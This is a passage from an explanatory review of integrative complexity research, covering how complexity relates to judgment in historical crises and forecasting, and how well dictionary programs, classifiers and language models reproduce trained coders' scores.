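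In a conflict, the right amount of complexity depends on the opponent. The 2003 chapter argues that a stubborn or hostile adversary may respond best to an unequivocal message. Its main example is the Munich conference of 1938, where Hitler outmanoeuvred the comparatively complex British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. Morrison's data fit the example. Munich was among the highest-scoring crises, and Britain had the highest score of all when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. The United States had the lowest score in the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, which preceded its escalation of the Vietnam War. Few historians would cite any of these cases as an example of excellent judgment.

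More complex reasoning did not go with better moral judgment in the debate over slavery in the United States before the Civil War. In 1994 Tetlock, Armor and Peterson compared the complexity of the main factions' reasoning. Abolitionists and defenders of slavery both scored low, though most people today would say that the abolitionists were right and the defenders were terribly wrong. The highest scores went to moderates, who would have let slavery continue in many states to preserve the Union and avoid a war.

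According to the 2003 chapter, the moderates correctly predicted that ending slavery could mean a terrible war or the break-up of the country. Their complexity may well have helped them foresee the consequences of each policy. But it couldn't determine how much weight they should give the freedom of enslaved people, and a coder can't mark them down for giving it too little. This is why Suedfeld and colleagues call complexity "normatively neutral".

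### What a high score may reflect

The antebellum moderates also illustrate value pluralism, Tetlock's main explanation for differences between political groups. People reason in complex ways when they hold two important values and cannot fully satisfy both. The moderates cared about the Union as well as slavery, so they had something to trade off. An abolitionist who would accept the end of the Union had less need to compromise.

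The same idea may explain why American, British and Canadian politicians just left of centre tended to score higher than those further to either side. According to Tetlock, these politicians care strongly about both freedom and equality, which often conflict. A rival explanation is that liberal parties held power for much of the period, and people in power score higher whatever their ideology.

An experiment from 1986 supports Tetlock's explanation because it varied the issue. Moderate liberals who valued both equality and their own prosperity gave the most complex answers when he asked whether they would pay higher taxes to help the poor. Moderate conservatives who valued defence and prosperity gave the most complex answers when the taxes would pay for defence. If liberals were simply more complex thinkers, they should have scored higher on both questions. Students in another experiment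 wrote more complex essays about economic growth and the environment, which they saw as conflicting, than about economic growth and saving lives, which they didn't. Under this explanation, a high score may reflect how painful the writer finds a question rather than how well they answer it.

The same person's integrative complexity can vary by topic. Mikhail Gorbachev was consistently more complex about foreign policy than about the Soviet economy and domestic politics. A researcher who compared one leader's speeches on trade with another's on defence might therefore mistake a difference in subject for a difference in ability.

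Some of the variation in integrative complexity does seem to come from differences between people. Tetlock and colleagues asked 131 business students to write stories about six ambiguous pictures. The stories' complexity scores correlated at only 0.18 to 0.40 from one picture to another, but the average across all six was reasonably consistent. That average had almost no correlation with verbal and quantitative scores on a business-school aptitude test (0.08 and 0.10), so it wasn't just a measure of intelligence in this fairly able group.

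Assessors who didn't know the students' complexity scores observed 94 of them for a weekend. The complex students described themselves as creative, independent and flexible. The assessors of management skills rated them somewhat higher for initiative and for being objective about themselves. The personality assessors found them more critical, hostile and narcissistic, and less dependable. The simpler students seemed warmer and more considerate.

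| Characteristic | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.34 |
| Need for power | 0.30 |
| Narcissism | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Disagreeableness | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.43 |

These correlations are modest, and those for openness, disagreeableness and conscientiousness are probably too high, because the researchers calculated them from items they had picked for correlating with complexity in the same students. Still, 18 of the 100 descriptions on one standard personality list correlated significantly with complexity, when chance alone would produce about five. The complex students were also a little less keen on having people watch them all weekend, which may explain the harsh ratings.

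The students also spent three hours answering a fictional manager's mail, and the assessors scored their answers for analysis and judgment. Neither score appears among the significant correlates of complexity. This is the study's most direct test of whether people who reason with more complexity judge better, but a single exercise is a weak test.

Tetlock had previously emphasised that integrative complexity depends heavily on the situation. He and his colleagues concluded from these results that people can adjust it only within limits, and that researchers shouldn't dismiss the idea of stable differences between people.

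### Stress or performance?

Suedfeld and Tetlock have given different weight to two explanations for why the same person's score changes. Suedfeld emphasizes stress. In his cognitive manager model, complex thinking uses time, energy and attention, so people save it for problems that deserve it. When a serious problem appears, complexity rises. If the problem gets worse and these resources run out, complexity falls and the person looks for a simple way out, such as an attack.

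Experiments support part of this. Students reasoned with less complexity when researchers exposed them to noise, and another group did the same as an exam approached. During periods of social upheaval, scores also fell among novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association, even when they wrote about other subjects. They weren't managing the crisis, so they had little reason to posture about it.

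In other cases, complexity rose under stress. Men became more complex during personal crises such as illness or bereavement, and Morrison's leaders scored 0.11 higher when a crisis threatened their country's existence or risked grave damage. The model can account for both results if these people hadn't yet run out of resources. But a model that allows stress to raise or lower complexity can fit almost any pattern unless it predicts in advance when the rise will turn into a fall.

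Tetlock has argued that leaders may also adjust their language on purpose, to look firm or reasonable. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995) found in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* that American leaders showed significantly more integrative complexity in private than in public. Israeli prime ministers showed more when they asked parliament to support a conciliatory policy towards Arab states than when they argued for a tougher one. The added complexity might have been meant to persuade, or the conciliatory case might have been harder to make.

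Suedfeld and colleagues reply that posturing can't be the whole explanation. A government planning a surprise attack has reason to seem open-minded, yet its language becomes simpler. Saddam Hussein's language also became simpler as the UN's deadline for sanctions approached. Most comparisons between public and private texts didn't point to posturing either. Speechwriters don't seem to be responsible for the scores, at least in Canada, where prime ministers' prepared and spontaneous speeches were equally complex on average, according to Suedfeld and colleagues' 1992 chapter.

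A defender of the performance explanation could answer that Saddam wanted to look immovable, and that politicians write even their diaries with future readers in mind. In their 2003 chapter, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Karen Guttieri observe that this version of the argument can't be disproved. The stress explanation has a similar problem. A president may speak more simply during an election campaign than afterwards because the campaign was exhausting, because simple slogans won votes, or because a new president learns things that candidates don't know. The three authors conclude that a score can reflect both thinking and persuasion.

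Anyone who wants to use the score as evidence of good reasoning needs to choose between these explanations, because a person can learn to sound balanced without considering the other side. Someone who only wants to predict a war may not need to choose. Experiments in which people expect to justify their views to others are also relevant, because expecting an audience can change how people write.

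### When complexity should help

The evidence is most encouraging for questions of fact where several influences matter and no single rule settles the answer. Political forecasting involves such questions, and many experts are overconfident about it, so considering why a favourite theory might fail is likely to help. The benefit should shrink when one piece of evidence is decisive and the rest is noise, as in the dilution experiments. It should also shrink when time is short, or when an opponent treats every concession as weakness. On questions of value, a complex argument may describe the trade-off accurately and still strike the wrong balance.

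Suedfeld's model implies that good judges use about as much complexity as a problem needs. The 2003 chapter cites simulations with business executives that similarly suggest the important skill is recognising how much complexity a situation requires. If so, a researcher who pools easy and hard problems could find no correlation between complexity and good judgment, even though matching complexity to the problem matters a great deal.

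Most of the evidence also comes from the bottom half of the scale. The business students' averages ran from 1.0 to 4.0, with a mean of 2.2, and no crisis in Morrison's data averaged above 2.58. Researchers are therefore usually comparing people who barely acknowledge a second perspective with people who acknowledge one somewhat more often. Their results are little evidence of whether someone who regularly scores 6 judges better than someone who regularly scores 4.

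## Can software reproduce the scores of trained coders?

Scoring text on the scale of Morrison's 1.3 million paragraphs requires software, and so would scoring large numbers of reasoning traces. The scoring manual warns that simple content analysis can't replace a coder. Researchers have still tried to automate the scoring, first by counting words, then by weighting phrases, training classifiers on human scores and using language models.

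### Counting words

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a dictionary program that psychologists use to study emotion, personality and thinking style. It reports the percentage of a text's words that fall in each of its categories, such as "causation" and "certainty", and ignores word order. Robertson and colleagues used a version with 2,300 words in 72 categories.

Some researchers have used LIWC's built-in score for analytic thinking as a measure of integrative complexity. Its correlation with expert coders' scores is only 0.14, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in those scores.

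Others combine several categories. A common formula, which political scientists applied to Swiss parliamentary debates, adds seven of the percentages and subtracts three:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{IC}=\;&\text{long words}+\text{discrepancy}+\text{tentativeness}+\text{inclusion}+\text{causation}\\&+\text{insight}+\text{inhibition}-\text{certainty}-\text{negation}-\text{exclusion}\end{aligned}$$

*Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning* (Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory behind the formula. Words of six or more letters suggest sophistication, "perhaps" suggests openness to other views, and "because" suggests that the writer has connected two things. "Always" and "not" suggest that the writer accepts only one view. The formula also subtracts points for "but", on the theory that people use it to rule out other interpretations.

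To see where this goes wrong, take the metro forecast that scored 3 earlier:

> The tunnels and stations are finished, which points to an opening on time. The signalling has failed two safety tests, which points to a delay.

Now compare it with another invented forecast of the same length:

> I know the line will open on time because the tunnels and stations are finished. Perhaps people who think it could slip should consider glasses.

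Each passage has 25 words, so every word that matches a category adds 4 points. The counts below use only the example words that Dobbrick and colleagues list for each category.

| Category | Balanced forecast | Dismissive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Long words | 9 | 9 |
| Discrepancy | 0 | 2 (could, should) |
| Tentativeness | 0 | 1 (perhaps) |
| Inclusion | 1 (and) | 1 (and) |
| Causation | 0 | 1 (because) |
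| Insight | 0 | 3 (know, think, consider) |
| Inhibition and the three subtracted categories | 0 | 0 |
| **Formula score** | **40** | **68** |
| **Coder's score** | **3** | **1** |

A coder would give the second passage a 1 because its writer looks only at the building work and mocks anyone who disagrees. The "perhaps" is sarcastic, and the writer uses "consider" only to suggest that people visit an optician. The first writer weighs two kinds of evidence but uses none of the words that the formula rewards except "and" and some long words.

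The same thing happens with less contrived answers. *Integrative and syntactic complexity’s role in decision-making under uncertainty* gives this sample answer for a score of 1: "I chose the blue ball because it seems like the safest choice." The formula would reward "because", even though the speaker gives one reason and considers nothing else.

### Weighting phrases

*Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway et al., 2014) introduced AutoIC, a program that follows the coding rules more closely. To build its dictionary, experienced coders searched for words and phrases associated with complex or simple writing, using trees of synonyms to widen the search. The dictionary has more than 3,500 root words and phrases in 13 categories, which carry different numbers of points.

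AutoIC splits a document into paragraphs of equal length and gives each a starting score of 1. It adds points for phrases that suggest differentiation. "On the other hand" adds 2, because people rarely use it without distinguishing two things. "Apart from" is weaker evidence, since it also occurs in sentences like "I do not wish to be apart from you." Differentiation phrases together can raise a paragraph's score to at most 3, and a higher score also requires integration phrases, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with". The document's score is the average of its paragraphs' scores.

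The program also gives separate scores for dialectical and elaborative complexity. The University of Montana's *Automated Integrative Complexity* page offers it free for academic research.

The cap at 3 copies an important rule of hand scoring, but AutoIC still depends on the words on its lists. It would probably give a 3 to the earlier sentence ending "on the other hand only a fool would doubt it", which a coder would score 1. It could easily underrate the balanced metro forecast, which contains no such phrase. AutoIC also splits a document into equal lengths, which can separate a claim from the objection to it, whereas a coder would keep them together as one idea.

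### One passage or many

Across nine data sets and more than 1,300 paragraphs, AutoIC's scores had an average correlation of 0.46 with those of human coders. On texts its developers hadn't used to build it, the correlation was 0.41. Six later comparisons, on material ranging from religious documents to health counselling, found correlations between 0.46 and 0.53.

A correlation of 0.46 accounts for 21% of the variation in coders' scores. If we used AutoIC to predict a coder's score for a paragraph, our typical error would be only 11% smaller than if we guessed the average every time. AutoIC is therefore little help in deciding whether a particular passage deserves a 2 or a 3.

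For whole documents the average correlation was 0.82. Averaging helps because some paragraphs get too many points and others too few, and these errors partly cancel out. If all the paragraphs in a document were equally complex and the program's errors were independent, averaging $k$ of them would raise a correlation of $r$ to

$$r_k=\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r^2}}$$

With $r=0.46$, this gives 0.76 for five paragraphs and 0.85 for ten. A researcher comparing hundreds of speeches can therefore get useful averages from a program that is unreliable on any one paragraph.

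The errors aren't fully independent, though. If someone says "on the other hand" out of habit, AutoIC will overrate many of their paragraphs, and averaging a thousand scores won't remove the bias. A language model that habitually uses such a phrase would cause the same problem across all its traces.

On the coders' standard test, AutoIC achieved an alpha of 0.72. *Finding uncommon ground*, which used the program to score posts on an extremist forum, describes this as "just below" the 0.85 of human scorers. The comparison is probably too generous. The 0.85 that coders need in order to qualify is a correlation, and for two scorers whose scores vary equally, the usual form of alpha is higher than the correlation:

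$$\alpha=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.46 gives an alpha of 0.63, close to the average of 0.62 that Conway and colleagues report for their nine data sets. By the same conversion, an alpha of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, well below 0.85. Conway and colleagues call the overlap with human scores "only modest" and say that hand scoring is still needed.

### Learning from scored passages

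Robertson and colleagues object to measuring agreement by correlation at all. AutoIC gives scores such as 2.6, which the manual doesn't allow because each level describes features that are either present or absent. They therefore rounded these scores down and counted exact matches.

They also trained a classifier on 639 passages that people had already scored. For each passage, a program recorded which of 312 vocabulary items appeared and what proportion of the words were adjectives, adverbs and other parts of speech. It then built 500 decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about those features. Each tree helped correct the errors of the trees before it, and together they chose one of the seven levels. Robertson and colleagues tried both systems on the 30 passages of the official coding test, with these results:

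| Official score | Passages | Classifier correct | AutoIC correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 to 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **16** | **13** |

A difference of three passages is too small to show which system is better, and AutoIC's scores were closer to the official ones on average. The bottom row is more informative because neither system correctly scored any of its five passages, and explicit integration starts at a score of 5. The classifier had few such passages to learn from, since its training set had only 20 with a score of 5 and two with a 7.

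An earlier classifier by Kannan Ambili and Rasheed looks more accurate, scoring about 0.8 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, but it only sorted texts into low (1 and 2), medium (3 to 5) and high (6 and 7). The medium group combines passages that merely mention two perspectives with passages that explain how they relate, so the classifier did not make one of the hardest distinctions on the scale.

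### Philosophers and Donald Trump

In 2020 AutoIC's developers published five more tests of its validity. They first compared groups of texts whose scores ought to differ. Fourteen classic works of philosophy averaged 2.60, American presidents' State of the Union speeches averaged 2.10, and more than 37,000 essays by ordinary people about their beliefs averaged 1.96.

The developers then compared excerpts from the philosophers with Donald Trump's remarks in the three 2016 presidential debates. AutoIC gave the philosopher the higher score in all 153 comparisons. The classifier from Robertson and colleagues did so in 51.

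However, a program can separate two groups of texts without measuring integrative complexity. Philosophical books and televised debates also differ in subject, vocabulary and sentence length, and a program that measured only average word length might pass the same test. The developers acknowledge that findings like these could have causes unrelated to complexity.

The test was also smaller than the number 153 suggests, because it paired 51 excerpts with only three debates. The classifier gave every philosopher a 3, so its 51 successes must all come from one debate that it scored below 3, and its 102 failures from the other two. If it had given those two debates a 2, it would have had a perfect record too.

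The other three tests checked whether AutoIC could reproduce results from hand scoring. In one, hand scoring had shown that counselling sessions with smokers who went on to quit were less complex than sessions with smokers who tried and failed. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations in the hand-scored data and 0.77 when AutoIC scored the same 1,100 paragraphs. It fell to 0.39 when AutoIC scored all 6,906 paragraphs from the sessions. This is better evidence than the Trump comparison, because both groups were having the same kind of conversation. Even so, AutoIC may only be detecting that people who are determined to quit say "maybe" and "but" less often.

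AutoIC did less well with presidents. Coders found that complexity fell by about a third of a standard deviation between the first and last State of the Union speeches of a president's first term. With AutoIC, the fall was 0.06. Coders also found that the pattern over the term differed between presidents who won re-election and those who lost, but AutoIC scores showed no difference. Among public figures, the correlation between conservatism and complexity was −0.37 with hand scoring and −0.12 with AutoIC. The developers suggest that the effects shrank partly because AutoIC scored different paragraphs. Finding no effect with AutoIC is therefore weak evidence that coders wouldn't find one.

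### Why dictionary scores fail

Dobbrick and colleagues tested the ten-category formula on 4,800 online comments about religion and secularism, half in English and half in German. Trained coders had scored the comments with high agreement. The formula's correlation with their scores was −0.07 in English and 0.01 in German, so it did not reproduce the coders' scores for these texts.

The formula relies on three assumptions, and Dobbrick and colleagues tried to relax them one at a time. One, the bag-of-words assumption, is that word order and grammar don't matter, so "my cat is bad" and "is not my cat bad?" could count as equivalent. To relax it, they discarded words that followed a negation, kept only certain parts of speech, or reduced words to their basic forms.

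The transfer assumption is that a dictionary that works on one kind of text will work on another. The researchers adapted the dictionary by adding words typical of very simple or fairly complex comments in their own data. The additivity assumption is that a scorer can add up the category percentages using weights fixed in advance. They replaced those weights with ones learned from the coders' scores, and also tried decision trees, which can treat a category differently depending on the others.

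| Method | Correlation with coders, English | Correlation with coders, German |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Best result from adjusting for grammar | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Best result from adding typical words | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Learned weights for the ten categories | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Decision trees on the ten categories | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Decision trees on all categories | 0.70 | 0.71 |
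| Decision trees on the full text | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Dobbrick and colleagues conclude that the formula's main weakness is additivity. In English, some of the learned weights also had the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts. Exclusion words such as "but" and "without", which the formula subtracts, had a large positive weight, and long words had a small negative one. The positive weight for exclusion words fits the coding rules better, since people often use "but" to introduce a second consideration.

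The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of additivity. The new weights came from other comments in the same collection, so they also adapted the scorer to this kind of text. Most of the improvement came with the decision trees, which may have used comment length. Longer comments tended to get higher scores, so Dobbrick and colleagues removed the word count when they used all the categories. But the percentages still partly reflect length. In a ten-word comment, every category's percentage has to be a multiple of ten. Comparing comments of similar length would show how much of the improvement came from length.

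### Language models as scorers

Researchers have used language models to help build scorers as well as to assign scores. In a project on Chinese and English texts, researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate extra training texts, because hand-scored ones are scarce. A smaller language model turned each text into numbers, and a neural network learned to predict the score from them. On English texts, the network's predictions had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.62 for overall complexity, 0.60 for elaborative complexity and 0.51 for dialectical complexity. When the researchers applied the English-trained network to Chinese without any Chinese examples, the overall correlation fell to 0.31. After training on a small number of Chinese texts, it rose to 0.73, but the dialectical correlation was only 0.51, the same as in English. The weaker dialectical result matters because only that score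 shows whether a writer has considered the opposing case.

Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026), in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, had a language model write short programs that measure features such as sentence structure, connecting words and variety of vocabulary. A regression then combined these features to predict integrative complexity scores. The intraclass correlation with human coders was 0.77 on 155 official practice passages and 0.73 on 2,344 English online comments. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure is lower when a scorer is consistently too high or too low. These results are well above AutoIC's, but the regression was fitted to other passages from the same collections, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of text.

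In that system, the language model wrote code and never judged a passage's integrative complexity itself. The more obvious approach is to give a model the manual and a passage and ask for a score. Few published studies seem to have compared such scores with those of trained integrative complexity coders, but Madl and Cook-Greuter tried the approach on a related task, scoring ego development. Ego development is a theory of how adults come to understand themselves and other people in more complex ways, and coders assign people to its stages by reading how they finish incomplete sentences.

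The prompt contained an instruction to determine the person's stage in Cook-Greuter's system and "only output stage and nothing else", followed by the scoring manual. GPT-4o matched the expert's stage for 40.1% of people and o3 for 44.9%. Always choosing the most common stage would have been right 36.3% of the time. Some of the models' answers were wrong by three or four stages.

A third model, further trained on material from the manual, reached 59.2%. The best system broke the task into smaller judgments. The same model rated every completed sentence on dozens of narrow scales, such as how far the writer's motivation came from within, and a classifier trained on expert scores combined the ratings. The system matched the expert for 86.1% of people, about as often as trained human scorers agree with each other. Explanation Quality Markers, which *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language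 Explanations* (2026) compares with AutoIC and LIWC, also rely on many narrow ratings.

Direct prompting could do better than these poor results, because the prompt was very short and GPT-4o and o3 are old models by late-2026 standards. On a related scale of adult development, other researchers refined their prompt, took the median of several runs and reached a weighted kappa of 0.78 on 58 single sentences. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

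Software would also need to recognise passages of pure calculation, which many reasoning traces contain and the coding rules exclude. Madl and Cook-Greuter left out the comments that coders had marked as unscorable, so their results don't show whether software can do this. A program that can't would give a page of arithmetic a complexity score like any other text.

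## Does the text of a forecast predict its accuracy?

Software can agree with trained coders and still measure something of no practical use. Forecasting tournaments let researchers test whether its scores predict accuracy. A participant might predict whether a parliament will approve a treaty by June, giving a probability and, optionally, a rationale, which is a written explanation of the forecast. After the deadline, researchers can calculate a Brier score. They can also compare forecasters who answered the same question, which controls for its difficulty.

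### The language of good forecasters

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It ranked the users by accuracy and compared the writing of the best 500 with that of the worst 500. The best forecasters wrote longer rationales, used more numbers, and more often quoted outside sources, referred to the past and expressed uncertainty. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the" were typical of good forecasters, while "will continue to" and "there will be" were typical of poor ones.

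A classifier given all of a user's rationales could tell whether the user was in the better or worse half of forecasters about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when Zong and colleagues gave three classifiers only each user's first rationale, 64 to 67 of the 100 users each classifier ranked highest were in the better half. Ranking users by the accuracy of their first forecast found 62, and that ranking can't be made until the outcome is known.

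Zong and colleagues also compared forecasts by the same person, using 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. The result for uncertainty was reversed, with an analyst's more accurate forecasts containing fewer uncertain statements. Zong and colleagues suggest that good forecasters hedge more than poor ones, but that each person is more likely to be right when they hedge less.

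That would be an example of Simpson's paradox, but the evidence is weak because the two results come from different people doing different jobs. Among the 19 analysts, those who hedged more tended to make smaller errors, but the rank correlation was −0.24, which could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

### Comparison classes and conflicting evidence

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that accurate forecasters use comparison classes more often. These are sets of similar past cases that show how often an event happens. They also expected accurate forecasters to write with more dialectical complexity, since weighing conflicting evidence should make them less overconfident.

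Their preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, illustrates the first hypothesis with a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored, and another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The date of the last launch is a starting point for estimating a probability, but the remark about Kim could support almost any estimate.

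The researchers detected comparison classes with a classifier they trained on 200 rationales, half of which used such a class. The classifier relies on individual words, such as "average", "last" and "between". On more than 300 other rationales, its scores correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's ratings, so it is a fairly rough measure. For the complexity scores, they used AutoIC, the phrase-weighting program.

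The first of their two studies covered a 2019 tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It included 27,507 rationales by 485 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The second used four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, which won an IARPA tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. It included 69,263 rationales and 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year). In both studies, the researchers averaged each person's text scores and correlated the averages with that person's accuracy.

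| Feature of the rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 485 forecasters | Correlation with accuracy, 1,948 forecaster-years |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Overall integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Length could explain some of this. In the first study, word count correlated at 0.12 with accuracy and above 0.70 with comparison classes and all three complexity scores. For example, AutoIC gave 1.5 to a short rationale that North Korea would keep testing missiles to show its independence, and 4 to a much longer one that covered the country's past behaviour, Donald Trump's other problems and the risk of angering China. The longer rationale also had two sentences beginning with "However", the kind of word AutoIC counts.

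Elaborative complexity, which comes from giving several reasons for the same side, had a correlation of 0.11 with accuracy, no better than length. Dialectical complexity was a significantly better predictor. If its correlation with length is 0.70, its correlation with accuracy is still about 0.16 after controlling for length. The same calculation reduces the figure for elaborative complexity to 0.04, so giving more reasons for the same conclusion seems to predict little about accuracy beyond what length already predicts.

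The result for tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", agreed with Zong and colleagues in the first study but did not replicate in the larger one, where it was close to zero and not significant. The Good Judgment Project had also randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. The training made them more accurate but reduced their use of tentative words, perhaps because they used numbers instead.

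Training and teamwork both increased accuracy, and both led to more comparison classes and more dialectical complexity in the writing. Karvetski and colleagues could attribute these changes to training and teamwork because people were randomly assigned to them. But this doesn't show that the changes in the writing reflect what made people more accurate. For example, someone who joins a team also gets information from teammates and has to address their objections in writing.

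### Sixty patterns and one score

Christopher Karvetski was also joint first author, with Sheldon Huang, of *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, published in June 2026. This study replaces word counts with Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), sixty reasoning patterns that a language model scores in a written rationale. The researchers took the patterns from forecasting practice and the psychology of judgment, and predicted in advance how most of them would relate to accuracy. These are some examples:

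| Pattern | What the forecaster does | Predicted relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | Uses past cases or data, for example to find a base rate | Positive |
| Timing | Takes into account how much time is left before the deadline | Positive |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | States a probability that fits the argument | Positive |
| Dialectical Reasoning | Acknowledges factors that point to different conclusions | Positive |
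| Confirmation Bias | Gives evidence for one outcome without looking for evidence of others | Negative |
| Extreme Confidence | States that the event will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | Negative |
| Speculative Terms | Speculates using words like "could" or "might" | Negative |

The scoring prompt contained the question, the possible answers, the rules for deciding the outcome, the date, the forecaster's probability and rationale, and the names and descriptions of all sixty patterns. GPT-4o scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. In the paper's example, a forecaster wrote on 20 December 2013 that six-party talks with North Korea had a 2% chance of resuming before the new year, because time was running out and Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. A scorer would presumably give this rationale a 2 for Timing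 and a 0 for Statistical Reasoning.

The rationales came from the same Good Judgment Project data as the second study by Karvetski and colleagues, so the results aren't independent of that study. Of 424,764 rationales, more than 37,000 consisted only of the words "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of only 35 words. Scoring all of them cost about $400.

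The researchers combined the pattern scores with LASSO, a form of regression that favours simple models. It chooses weights $\beta_j$ for the pattern scores $x_{ij}$ to predict accuracy $y_i$, but adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_jx_{ij}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

A larger $\lambda$ removes more patterns from the model by setting their weights to exactly zero. The predicted accuracy is the rationale's composite EQM score. To avoid testing the model on the data used to fit it, the researchers divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and scored the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every group. They used the same procedure for the 122 features from older methods, including LIWC categories, AutoIC scores and the comparison-class classifier.

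They measured each forecast's accuracy relative to the crowd by subtracting its Brier score from the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts. Suppose the median was 30% and the forecaster said 10%. The forecast scores $0.09-0.01=+0.08$ if the event didn't happen and $0.49-0.81=-0.32$ if it did. To measure each forecaster's accuracy, they averaged that person's standardised Brier scores over a season, and included only people with at least ten usable rationales.

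The researchers had registered their two main hypotheses and methods of analysis in March 2025. Under both hypotheses, EQMs would predict accuracy better than the older methods, and the data supported both.

| Correlation with accuracy | EQMs | Older methods |
|---|---|---|
| 55,463 single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 1,770 forecaster-seasons | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Although 0.19 is three times 0.06, it still means the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts.

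For single forecasts, 23 of the individual patterns had a highly significant correlation with accuracy, 21 of them in the predicted direction. But the LASSO weights aren't a simple guide to good reasoning. Forecast and Rationale Align had the largest positive weight in both the model for single forecasts and the model for forecasters, while Dialectical Reasoning had a weight of zero in both. The models could predict accuracy without Dialectical Reasoning, but it may still be related to accuracy, because LASSO often drops a pattern that overlaps with others.

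The evidence on hedging and confidence was also mixed. Extreme Confidence had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, yet a pattern for calling the outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight. Speculative Terms had a negative weight in both models. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, better forecasters tended to complain more that the situation was too complex to forecast.

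Part of GPT-4o's advantage over the older methods may come from its prompt, which included the question and the stated probability as well as the rationale. The older methods had only the rationale, so they could not detect a mismatch such as a forecaster calling a coup very unlikely and then giving it a 45% probability. Scoring the rationales with GPT-4o again, but without the probability, would show how much of the 0.19 comes from the text alone.

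### Why the correlation is higher for forecasters

Single outcomes are a noisy measure of judgment. Suppose Anna and Ben forecast many unrelated events, each of which has a 60% chance of happening. Anna correctly says 60% every time, while Ben says 80%. When an event happens, Ben gets the better Brier score, 0.04 against Anna's 0.16. When it doesn't, Anna gets 0.36 and Ben gets 0.64. Anna's long-run average is better, at 0.24 against 0.28, but Ben scores better on 60% of the questions.

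Anna has a 75% chance of being ahead after 20 questions and about a 98% chance after 100. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, similarly says it takes around 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably.

The same averaging raises the correlation between text and accuracy. Suppose that lasting skill accounts for a share $s$ of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts, and the rest is luck or specific to the question. Suppose also that each forecaster has a stable text score whose correlation with skill is $\rho$. The correlation between the text score and average accuracy over $k$ forecasts is then

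$$r_k=\rho\sqrt{\frac{ks}{1+(k-1)s}}$$

With $s=0.05$ and $\rho=0.65$, the correlation is 0.15 for one forecast, 0.38 for the average of ten and 0.51 for the average of thirty. It rises because averaging reduces the effect of luck, while the text score is equally informative about skill in all three cases.

These values of $s$ and $\rho$ are invented, and the real comparison is less clean because the measure of forecasters' accuracy also includes their later updates, while the measure for single forecasts uses only the forecast that came with the rationale. Still, the example shows why 0.51 overstates the score's ability to pick out a good forecast. That figure applies to someone deciding whom to consult after reading ten or more rationales from each forecaster. Someone with a single rationale should expect something closer to 0.19.

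The difference mattered when the researchers tried to improve group forecasts by taking the first 30 forecasts on a question and combining only the ten or twenty with the highest scores. Choosing forecasters by their average EQM scores gave some of the clearest improvements, while choosing individual rationales by their own scores did little, especially when the researchers combined the forecasts by taking the median. A median already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts, so removing them helps little.

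### Would another model give the same scores?

The researchers also scored every rationale with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its agreement with GPT-4o across the sixty patterns was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59). Agreement was high for patterns such as Statistical Reasoning but only slightly better than chance for some others. The composite score was more stable than the scores for individual patterns. When computed from Gemini's scores, it correlated with accuracy at 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

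Small changes to the prompt had a limited effect on GPT-4o's scores. Between 82% and 95% of the scores stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the patterns, left out the request for a one-sentence summary or changed the output format.

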